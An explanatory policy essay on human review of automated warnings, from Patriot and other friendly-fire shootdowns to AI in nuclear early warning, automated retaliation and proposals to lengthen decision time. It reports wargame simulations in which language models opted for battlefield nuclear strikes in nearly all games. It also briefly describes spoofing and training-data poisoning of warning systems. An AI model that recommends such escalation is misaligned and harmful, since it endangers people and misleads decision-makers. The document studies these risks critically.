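The second look failed because preparing the launchers also removed the last barrier to firing. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

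Hawley had given a slightly different account ten years earlier in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), where he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for prevention because, if the track was false from the start, the operators were judging a missile that did not exist and would not have thought to check the F/A-18's identity.

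### What the Patriot reviews concluded about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same area, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board also found that the military's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query was therefore weak evidence that it was hostile.

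Hawley traced the problem to the Army's overconfidence in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army gave the system to less experienced crews and shortened their training. Operational tests had shown that the software could confuse one kind of target with another, but operator training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question".

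In a 2003 briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the Army also said that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the crews' skill at keeping track of aircraft. Keeping track of aircraft would have exposed both mistakes.

Hawley had warned about these risks in a 1992 paper, so he had a stake in the explanation. But the Defense Science Board also blamed excessive trust in the software and recommended more operator control. Neither wanted to abandon automation. Hawley accepted that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

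The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Flight PS752, 8 January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at US forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for a response. It did not close its airspace to airliners. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, which had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died.

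Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. They found that the crew had moved their missile unit without realigning its radar with north. The resulting error of about 107 degrees made an airliner leaving Tehran look like a target approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission.

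Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a Revolutionary Guard commander, said soon after the crash that the operator had ten seconds to decide. That limit may help explain why the operator fired the first missile. The second hit about 25 seconds after the first, so the operator had some time to reconsider.

A Canadian government forensic team issued its own report in June 2021. The team also thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. But it put much more responsibility than Iran's report did on senior officials, who had left the airspace open and failed to control their air defences properly. Iran's report had concentrated on mistakes at the missile unit.

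The Canadian team could not examine the missile unit or interview its crew, so the evidence for the misaligned radar and the lost message comes mainly from Iran. The Canadian criticism does not depend on those details, because civilian controllers knew which aircraft had just taken off, and closing the airspace would have protected the passengers even if the operator had made the same mistakes.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

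On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from the Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The jet was returning from a mission against Houthi forces in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). Nobody died, but the Gettysburg nearly hit a second jet.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. In a statement quoted by Janes, it blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up firmly when they think a decision is wrong) on the cruiser. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw what was about to happen, it was too late to call the code word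 for possible friendly fire.

A press report carried by Ubiratã Online quotes the investigation as finding that the captain lacked a clear picture of the situation and that his team could not help him regain one. The investigation found the decisions to shoot wrong "when measured across the totality of information available" to him. The Vincennes inquiry had judged Rogers by a more lenient standard, whether he acted reasonably on what his crew told him. The correct altitude was also available on the Vincennes, so the stricter standard might have led to a harsher verdict on Rogers.

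Officials considered the shootdown preventable even though the Truman group had faced continuous threats from missiles and drones, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The carrier's staff knew that their jets were coming back. The cruiser's crew failed to recognise their own side's aircraft, even though, unlike the Vincennes crew, they did not have to work out the intentions of an unknown aircraft.

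### Kuwait, March 2026

During the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data also attributed the losses to friendly fire.

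The US military first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery on the ground. But *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National News) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the jets. If so, the mistake may have come more from how a pilot identified other aircraft than from how a ground crew supervised a computer. The US military said at the time that it was investigating, and these reports do not explain why the Kuwaitis thought the jets were hostile.

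### The cases side by side

| Case | What the machine showed | Cross-check available | Time used | Cause found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and one stray military code | Altitude on the crew's own consoles | 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning | False reports by the crew under stress |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | IFF, which had failed; links to other units were incomplete | Little, as the target seemed to be heading for the battery | Wide criteria, failed IFF, rules and training |
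| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A planned second look | None after the launchers were ready | Radar interference, automatic mode and a misunderstood order |
| PS752, 2020 | An aircraft approaching Tehran, by Iran's account | Civilian controllers, but the call to the command centre failed | Ten seconds, by Iran's account | Misaligned radar and firing without permission; Canada also blamed senior officials |
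| Gettysburg, 2024 | A returning jet that the crew took for a missile | The carrier's knowledge of its own flights | A few minutes | Poor joint training, backup and cohesion |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mistaken identity, reason unexplained |

Someone nearby usually had the information that would have prevented the mistake. More time might have helped the PS752 operator reach his command centre. It would have helped the Vincennes crew less, unless someone had used it to look at a console, and it would not have helped the F/A-18 once the launchers were ready.

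### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Investigators study disasters far more closely than correct decisions, so this list is weak evidence of how often crews get it wrong. Even for Patriot, which has the best totals, the error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries in 2003, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 coalition sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board thought the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate lower still.

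The 18 percent is also very uncertain. The 11 engagements were not a random sample, because the crews shared the same software, rules and training. Even if they had been, the true share of mistaken shots could plausibly range from about 2 to 52 percent.

None of these figures measures how well people checked the machine, because that would also require a count of the mistakes that crews caught. If Patriot wrongly classified friendly aircraft as missiles four times in 2003, the two losses would mean that crews stopped half of the mistakes. If it did so 200 times, they would have stopped 99 percent.

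For the Vincennes, the closest thing to a total is civilian air traffic. US Department of Defense investigators put this at more than 1,000 flights a week in the Gulf area, which would be more than 50,000 over the year or so that US warships had been escorting tankers there. But most of these flights never approached a ship in the middle of a gunfight, so they were much easier to judge.

Some mistaken shots also leave no wreckage to investigate. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at a US drone by mistake, and the missiles missed only because of a technical fault, according to a report carried by Ubiratã Online.

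A list of mistaken shootdowns also leaves out crews who fired too late or not at all. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the US frigate Stark by mistake, and the ship did not shoot back. The Navy then made clear to captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Fourteen months later, Rogers had the Stark in mind when he fired at Flight 655.

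## Does more automation give people more time or less?

The US Army let Patriot fire automatically because a heavy missile attack could leave people too little time to approve each shot. Under most proposals for nuclear warning, software would only sort the sensor data, and people would still judge the warning and decide whether to launch. Supporters expect this to leave people more time for that judgment, while critics expect it to leave them less. Much of the argument concerns machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that people wrote.

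### The case that it gives more time

US warning computers already detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how AI could speed up the interpretation. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and spot unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

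On Blair's timeline, software that cut the assessment from three minutes to one would give the president about nine minutes to decide instead of seven. But data from the northern radars would arrive no sooner, so the extra two minutes would come before any radar evidence. Even an instant assessment would save only about three minutes, less than the five that staff may need to get the president and advisers on the line.

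Fewer false alarms might help more. In the earlier invented example, a sensor gave a false report on 0.1 percent of days. Suppose software removed 90 percent of those false reports without missing any more attacks. On an ordinary day, the probability that a single report signaled a real attack would rise from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Nearly all reports would still be false, but crews would have a tenth as many to investigate and more reason to take each one seriously.

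Some companies offer much earlier warning by predicting what an enemy will do before it launches anything. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its officials say they helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. In 2023, one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions, and 78 percent were right. That success rate can't show how well the product would predict a nuclear launch, because launches are far rarer than most events a company could count.

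The argument that automation gives people more time holds only if the deadline stays the same, the time saved goes to someone who can use it, and the software doesn't replace familiar mistakes with new ones that are harder to notice.

### The case that it gives less

Governments can use the minutes that automation saves for something other than judgment. If assessment took one minute instead of three, planners could use the other two to prepare more detailed strike options, and the president would still have seven minutes to decide. Solid-fuelled missiles, which can be launched faster, could have given presidents longer to decide, but they also made launch on warning practical. An early prediction of an attack could similarly tempt a government to attack first. The New Republic reports that the US military's plans for stopping missiles before launch include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes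 on the launchers.

Opponents can speed up too. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams warned in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI might shorten decision times so much that people would have to rely on it to keep up. If one side plans a conventional attack in an hour instead of a day, the other has less time to work out whether its nuclear forces are the target. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information and worsen their blind spots. Supporters of automation hope software will instead reduce the amount people have to read.

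Automation may also give reviewers a conclusion they can't check. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) imagine a US sergeant in 2028 who used to compare each warning with the sensor's settings and raw output. New software hides the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to report an incoming missile. His time limit may be no shorter than before, but he can check much less within it.

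The wording of a conclusion can hide its weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) gives the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. An analyst may look for more evidence if the software reports "fueling", but a report of "preparing to launch" already includes the software's guess about what the enemy intends.

The pessimistic case depends on governments choosing to use speed to act sooner and designers choosing to show reviewers less evidence. A president can instead refuse to launch before warheads land, and a display can keep the raw data. Horowitz (2026) argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether a country trusts its forces to survive a first strike. A country that does is less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. The countries that most need extra time may therefore be the most tempted to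 use automation to act faster.

### What can warning software learn from?

Software can learn what a rocket plume looks like from missile tests and space launches, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack for it to learn from. Falcone and colleagues expect developers to use simulations instead.

The lack of examples also limits testing. If software handles 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. Even that estimate assumes future events will resemble past ones. There is no record of real attacks from which to calculate a miss rate.

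If intelligence agencies are wrong about how an enemy's missiles fly, simulations based on their estimates will contain the same mistake, and software trained on those simulations will learn it. There may be few real launches to correct the error. The Soviet Union had a related problem with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased results contributed to the Soviet alarm over a NATO nuclear exercise in 1983.

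Software can also be confidently wrong about something new. Many classifiers give each category they know a score, s, and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

share for category i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^s over all categories)

Suppose the software's categories are a known Russian missile, a known Chinese missile and a harmless object. If an unfamiliar North Korean missile scores 6, 2 and 1 in those categories, the software would label it Russian with 98 percent confidence. The formula cannot show that none of the categories is right. A president could then consider retaliating against the wrong country.

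A similar mistake happened without machine learning in October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway, according to a summary in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. The percentage measured how well the echoes matched the computer's criteria for an attack, which evidently did not account for the Moon.

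Enemies may try to cause such errors. Falcone and colleagues describe two kinds of spoofing, or feeding false data into a warning system. A major nuclear power might hide real missiles to shorten the victim's decision window, while a weaker state or terrorist group might make false ones appear to start a war between others. An attacker could also tamper with the training data or parts from a supplier. False evidence can also reach leaders without passing through the sensors. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* reports Erin Dumbacher's warning that a faked video could convince a leader that an enemy was about to strike.

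Finally, one model may supply several displays. An officer might see a satellite alert, a radar track and an intelligence summary that all indicate an attack, when the same software had interpreted all three. An error in that software would be a common-cause failure, like the failed circuit of June 1980. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data. That would catch some errors, but if developers based both sets of training simulations on the same intelligence, both systems could make the same mistake.

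These limits matter most when software has to decide whether an event is an attack, and less when it looks for broken equipment, because sensors and computers produce plenty of data on normal operation. Some equipment checks don't need machine learning. A simple program can compare outgoing messages with incoming data, as NORAD's did after the June 1980 alarms, and officers can check its answer by comparing the numbers themselves.

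### Perimeter and automated retaliation

Automated retaliation deals with a different problem, which is how to strike back if the leaders are dead. The main example is the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. Outside accounts differ in detail but agree on the main steps:

1. Someone activates the system.
2. Sensors look for the radiation, ground shaking and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
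3. The system checks for contact with the leadership. In Depp and Scharre's account, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
4. If there is no contact, it passes launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers launch the command rockets, which order the remaining missiles to fire.

People therefore took the last step. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes three officers in the bunker, while other accounts mention only one. Depp and Scharre report that senior Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018, but those statements don't show whether Russia has added AI to it.

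Depp and Scharre write that Perimeter was meant to spare leaders a hasty decision, since retaliation would follow even if they died. It also waited for explosions, so a false report of missiles could not set it off by itself.

The drawback is a new way for an accident to lead to war. The officers in the bunker might mistake an accidental explosion and a communications failure for an attack when they could not reach anyone who knew more. A reserve command post that had received the preliminary command could make the same mistake.

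In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed something similar for the United States. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, they argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving too little time to respond, and that an attack might destroy the command system before a president could act. They concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

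Critics replied that the proposal would increase the danger of accidental war, and Tom Nichols, then a professor at the US Naval War College, made that a main part of his attack on it. Depp and Scharre accept that the new weapons are a problem but would respond by making US retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Another argument for a dead hand is that it makes retaliation certain, even if part of the command system fails. Orlando answers that deterrence also needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which depend on people.

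The critics' argument is stronger in the case of the United States. It mainly needs to protect the link between its submarines and someone with authority to give orders, and it can add command posts and radio links without letting a computer decide that a war has begun. A country with fewer survivable forces, or leaders who are easier to kill, has more reason to want automation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, advertises an explanation of why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

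Automating nuclear launch also appeals to people under pressure. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider runs a war game in which players fear losing control of their nuclear forces. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in many games, some players wanted to automate launch completely. They rarely explained how such a system would work, or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended.

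### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate a nuclear launch to frighten an opponent into backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments for *Out of the Loop*, later published as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

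| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes; 20 percent strongly opposed defying it, against 11 percent |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | No; about 39 percent in both versions | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

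The second and third experiments left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Each MP read both versions, while each member of the public read only one.

Automation made the MPs more cautious without making a nuclear attack seem more likely to them, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. The effect is modest, since nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs.

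Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it might bluff. They oppose building such systems. Their experiments show why a leader might want one but did not test whether it would work safely.

The invented Russian system is much more dangerous than Perimeter because it reacts to a warning instead of an explosion, and no officer in a bunker has to approve the launch. If a radar misidentified an airliner as a NATO bomber, the system could start a nuclear war.

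### What is in use in late 2026?

No public evidence shows that any country lets AI decide on a nuclear launch. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that a Pentagon strategy for linking all its forces includes nuclear command, control and communications, and relies on AI to interpret incoming data.

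| US use | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Partly automated detection and tracking of launches | Deployed | Agahi |
| AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran | Deployed | War on the Rocks |
| AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack | Being introduced | War on the Rocks |
| Machine learning that uses speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks | In development by Northrop Grumman for the Space Force in 2024; no public confirmation of use | Agahi |
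| AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats | Planned by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, in September 2026 | Agahi |
| Automated nuclear retaliation | Proposed by a few outside specialists | Schwartz and Horowitz |

An intelligence tool made for conventional war could also shape a president's view of whether an enemy is preparing a nuclear attack. In the Iran war, AI greatly reduced the time needed to select targets, according to Agahi. She cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, when discussing the danger of acting on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

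Much less is known about other countries. Britain, France and China have joined the United States in saying that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has made no such pledge. These statements reveal little about the software that analyses warnings. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that how each military integrates AI is a well-kept secret.

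Crisis simulations played by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are weak evidence about any of these systems. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between three models, and Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* reports that nearly all included battlefield nuclear strikes. In an earlier set of simulations that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, violent actions were less common than peaceful ones, so the results depend heavily on the models and the rules. The games can show that a chatbot might give a leader reckless advice, but not how often missile-tracking software gives false alarms or what a government would do with its warnings.

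### Where supporters and critics disagree

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in the ChinaTalk discussion that "AI has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve detection and early warning. He would exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp also see benefits in better warning, but want the Pentagon to first decide how much of the underlying data people must review and what they must do beyond approving the software's answer.

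Williams thinks that keeping a person in charge of the final decision isn't enough, because AI may already have shaped how that person sees the threat. Slovic and Lin are more worried, and think today's systems could help cause a nuclear war without any noticeable malfunction. Agahi sees real gains in checking sensors and filtering out false tracks, but doubts that software can understand the political context needed to tell a test from an attack.

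McGuire's boundary protects against a computer launching missiles by itself, but it does less to help a president who has only a few minutes and a single high-confidence assessment. His case is strongest for software that checks equipment or gives reviewers evidence they can inspect, and weakest for software that warns of an attack under way.

Trained crews could test whether automation gives people more time. They could judge the same simulated alarms with and without the software, including some that the software gets wrong. If crews with the software decided sooner but caught fewer of its mistakes, the software would have saved time without improving the review.

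## What would give human review more room?

Governments have responded to AI in nuclear command mainly with rules requiring a person to make the decision. Other proposals would give that person more time or better information by changing military forces, contacts between adversaries, or the evidence reviewers see.

### Rules that a person must decide

In 1948 the US National Security Council left the use of atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Knight-Boyle writes that the president's sole authority still comes largely from policy tradition, although people often cite the Constitution as its legal basis.

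In the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning. Software could therefore produce the warning as long as people carried out the order.

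International pledges on human control of nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. A missile warning informs the decision, so the French and British wording seems to cover it, while the US-Chinese wording may not.

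Both pledges appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications. Its preamble warns that AI could shorten "action and response windows", but the resolution sets no minimum time for review. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026.

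The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would go further on nuclear weapons by prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate them. The bill would keep the directive as the standard for other uses of AI in autonomous weapons, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

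In July 2026, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but the panel's approval does not make them law. The House passed its annual defence bill that month, while the Senate had failed to open debate on the legislation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

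The nuclear rules and the directive specify who decides, but not how long that person has, what evidence they can see, or how easily they can refuse. A president with two minutes, one computer's assessment and a page of strike options could satisfy all the nuclear rules. An air-defence operator with ten seconds to approve a shot might satisfy the directive.

### The case for being able to launch quickly

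The proposals that would add the most time weaken or remove the ability to launch within minutes. Chambers and colleagues defend that ability for three situations:

- **After a limited nuclear attack.** Russia might use a nuclear weapon in a war over the Baltic states, hoping that NATO would be too frightened or too slow to respond. A prompt response could discourage further strikes.
- **Before an enemy launches.** A country such as North Korea might be about to fire nuclear missiles that conventional strikes and missile defences could not reliably stop.
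- **Before US forces are lost.** An attack might be about to destroy the silo missiles or the command system.

They argue that in all three, an enemy who expects a quick response has less reason to attack. Allies who trust the United States to respond also have less reason to look for other protection. Keeping the option doesn't oblige a president to use it, and once given up it can't be restored during an attack.

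Harold Brown similarly suggested in 1970, before he became defense secretary, that launch on warning could make an attack on US silos "relatively risky and unattractive" for the Soviet Union (National Security Archive, 2019). A Reagan directive later ruled out relying irrevocably on it, but called for keeping Soviet planners strongly uncertain about what the United States would do.

Only the third situation requires a launch before warheads land. The first allows hours or days, and submarines could carry out the response. The second may leave only minutes, but the president would be acting on signs of preparation, which are weaker evidence than missiles in flight. Giving up launch on warning would therefore leave much of this case intact but would make an attack on the silos less risky for the attacker.

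The main proposals differ in how they would remove the deadline.

| Proposal | Time it could add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decide under attack | A few hours to cancel an order | Proposal from 2019 |
| End launch on warning | Days or longer, if command survives | The United States keeps the option |
| Take missiles off alert | Hours or days before silo missiles could launch | Official US reviews rejected it in 2009 and 2010 |
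| Retire silo missiles | No deadline from the silos | US law requires at least 400 missiles |
| Protect the command system | Days or longer | Modernisation was under way in 2019 |

### An order that the president can cancel

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, argues that presidents are wrong to think they must either launch immediately or do nothing. He proposes a third option called "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation while the missiles were still in flight, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. Bombers would take off at once to escape. If no warheads landed, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles would retaliate.

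A president would need much less evidence to give a delayed order. In the earlier example of a president who expects to lose any means of retaliating, an immediate launch makes sense only if the probability of an attack is above 50 percent. With a delayed order, a false alarm leads to war only if the cancellation fails. If the chance of failure is one in 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent.

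A president could therefore reasonably give the delayed order on evidence far too weak to justify a launch. But presidents might then give such orders more often, and stopping each mistaken one would depend on a cancellation getting through.

Winnefeld replies that a disaster would require a false warning, a presidential order, and either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or an incapacitated president with no successor available. He considers that combination extremely unlikely. His argument is weaker during a conventional war, when an enemy might already be attacking command satellites and computer networks. The bombers' take-off could also look like preparation for an attack.

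A president can already recall bombers, but Winnefeld considers them insufficient because they are only a small part of the force, are rarely on alert, and might not survive or stay in contact. He would keep the option of an immediate launch, so officers could still press a president to choose it.

### Ending launch on warning

Blair wanted to remove that option, so that the president would retaliate only after an attack had landed. William Odom, the White House adviser who had reported on the 1978 false alarm, made a similar case from inside the government in 1979. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. He also said that the US missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy US missiles arriving in a later strike.

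As a candidate, George W. Bush criticised the high alert status, but according to the National Security Archive neither he nor Barack Obama changed the quick-launch posture. Dumbacher thinks the US is unlikely to reform its retaliation policy.

The main objection is that an attacker could be more confident of destroying the silo missiles. One possible answer is to secretly stop planning to launch on warning, so that an attacker would still have to worry about a quick response. Chambers and colleagues warn that adversaries might find out. Even then, an attacker would have to trust that the president would follow the policy, and would still face retaliation from submarines.

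### Taking missiles off alert

A president could reverse a policy in a moment, so some critics also want a physical barrier to a quick launch. They propose taking missiles off alert, or de-alerting them, so that crews would need hours or days to make them ready again. The president could then no longer launch them within minutes, even if an adviser urged it.

De-alerting could start a race in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to restore their missiles to alert, and one starts six hours before the other. The country that started first will then have six hours when it can attack the other's missiles before they can be launched. Each country therefore has a reason to start early and to see the other's preparations as a threat. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review rejected lower alert rates for this reason. A bipartisan commission had rejected de-alerting the year before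 and recommended giving both the American and Russian presidents more time and information instead.

Chambers and colleagues add that crews who no longer trained for daily alert might lose their skills and so be more likely to make a mistake when a crisis put the missiles back on alert.

Supporters of de-alerting can answer that a six-hour lead gives much less advantage if the other country has submarines at sea that could still retaliate. This argument is stronger for the United States than for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles. According to Chambers and colleagues, Russia has also shown little interest in joint de-alerting.

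Chambers and colleagues also doubt that de-alerting would reassure anyone. Russia and China keep most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrison or port in peacetime, so they do not seem to fear a surprise American attack. But Chambers and colleagues consider a massive attack on the United States extremely unlikely, which suggests that de-alerting would add little risk in calm times. The objection about crises is stronger, because governments would probably put their forces back on alert just when a false alarm was most dangerous.

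### Retiring the silos, or making them matter less

Retiring the silo missiles would remove the deadline they create and leave none to put back on alert. Chambers and colleagues reply that silos make a disarming attack much harder, because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets spread over several thousand square miles. Winnefeld adds that silo missiles are insurance against a technical fault in other missiles or warheads.

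But the silos provide those targets whether or not the president would launch on warning, so the United States could keep them and still plan to ride out an attack. Each missile carries one warhead, so the United States would lose 400 warheads if all 400 missiles were destroyed. Blair estimated in 2018 that the two US submarines typically ready to launch in the Pacific could together fire about 200 warheads.

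Any plan to retire the silos would also need approval from Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, every year since fiscal year 2017 Congress has prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs. The 2026 defence act wrote that minimum into the permanent US Code.

Mobile missiles would be harder to destroy than missiles in silos. The Obama administration considered them as a way to give presidents more time, but decided to replace the existing silo missiles instead. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping a mobile version possible, though they expect it to be costly and politically unpopular.

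### Making it safe to wait

Blair disagreed with Chambers and colleagues about launching quickly, but they all wanted a command system that could survive an attack. The president can wait for better evidence if leaders, communications and submarines will survive. Blair wanted procedures that gave priority to evacuating the president and successors quickly. Chambers and colleagues recommended several communication routes and a mix of fixed and mobile command posts.

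Giving human review more room would be expensive and difficult. Planners designed the US command system for a sudden massive attack, but a more likely crisis might begin with weeks of conventional war and attacks on satellites and networks. In 2018, after decades of piecemeal upgrades, the Pentagon put the head of Strategic Command in charge of the whole system. A new centre for that work began operating the next year.

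The president gains that time only if the command system can be trusted to survive an attack. A stronger system would also make Winnefeld's delayed order safer, because a cancellation would be more likely to reach the forces.

Better sensors would help less. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes in a massive missile attack. They suggest prioritizing fewer false alarms over slightly earlier warning, partly by improving protection against cyberattack and continuing to use several independent sources.

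### Asking the other side

Unlike these changes, an explanation from the launching country can tell an officer what an unexpected missile is for, ideally before the launch. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching ICBMs or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Russia also notified the United States shortly before it fired its new Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine in November 2024. The notice gave American officers a reason to expect the launch before their sensors detected it.

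Advance notice of a launch can't prove that the launch is harmless, because an attacker could send one too. If countries announce 99 percent of harmless launches and attackers send a false notice 10 percent of the time, a notice divides the odds of an attack by about ten, but a missing notice multiplies them by 90. A lost notice becomes more alarming as countries announce their harmless launches more reliably. Notices therefore have to reach the people watching the screens, and Norway's notice in 1995 never reached the Russian radar crews.

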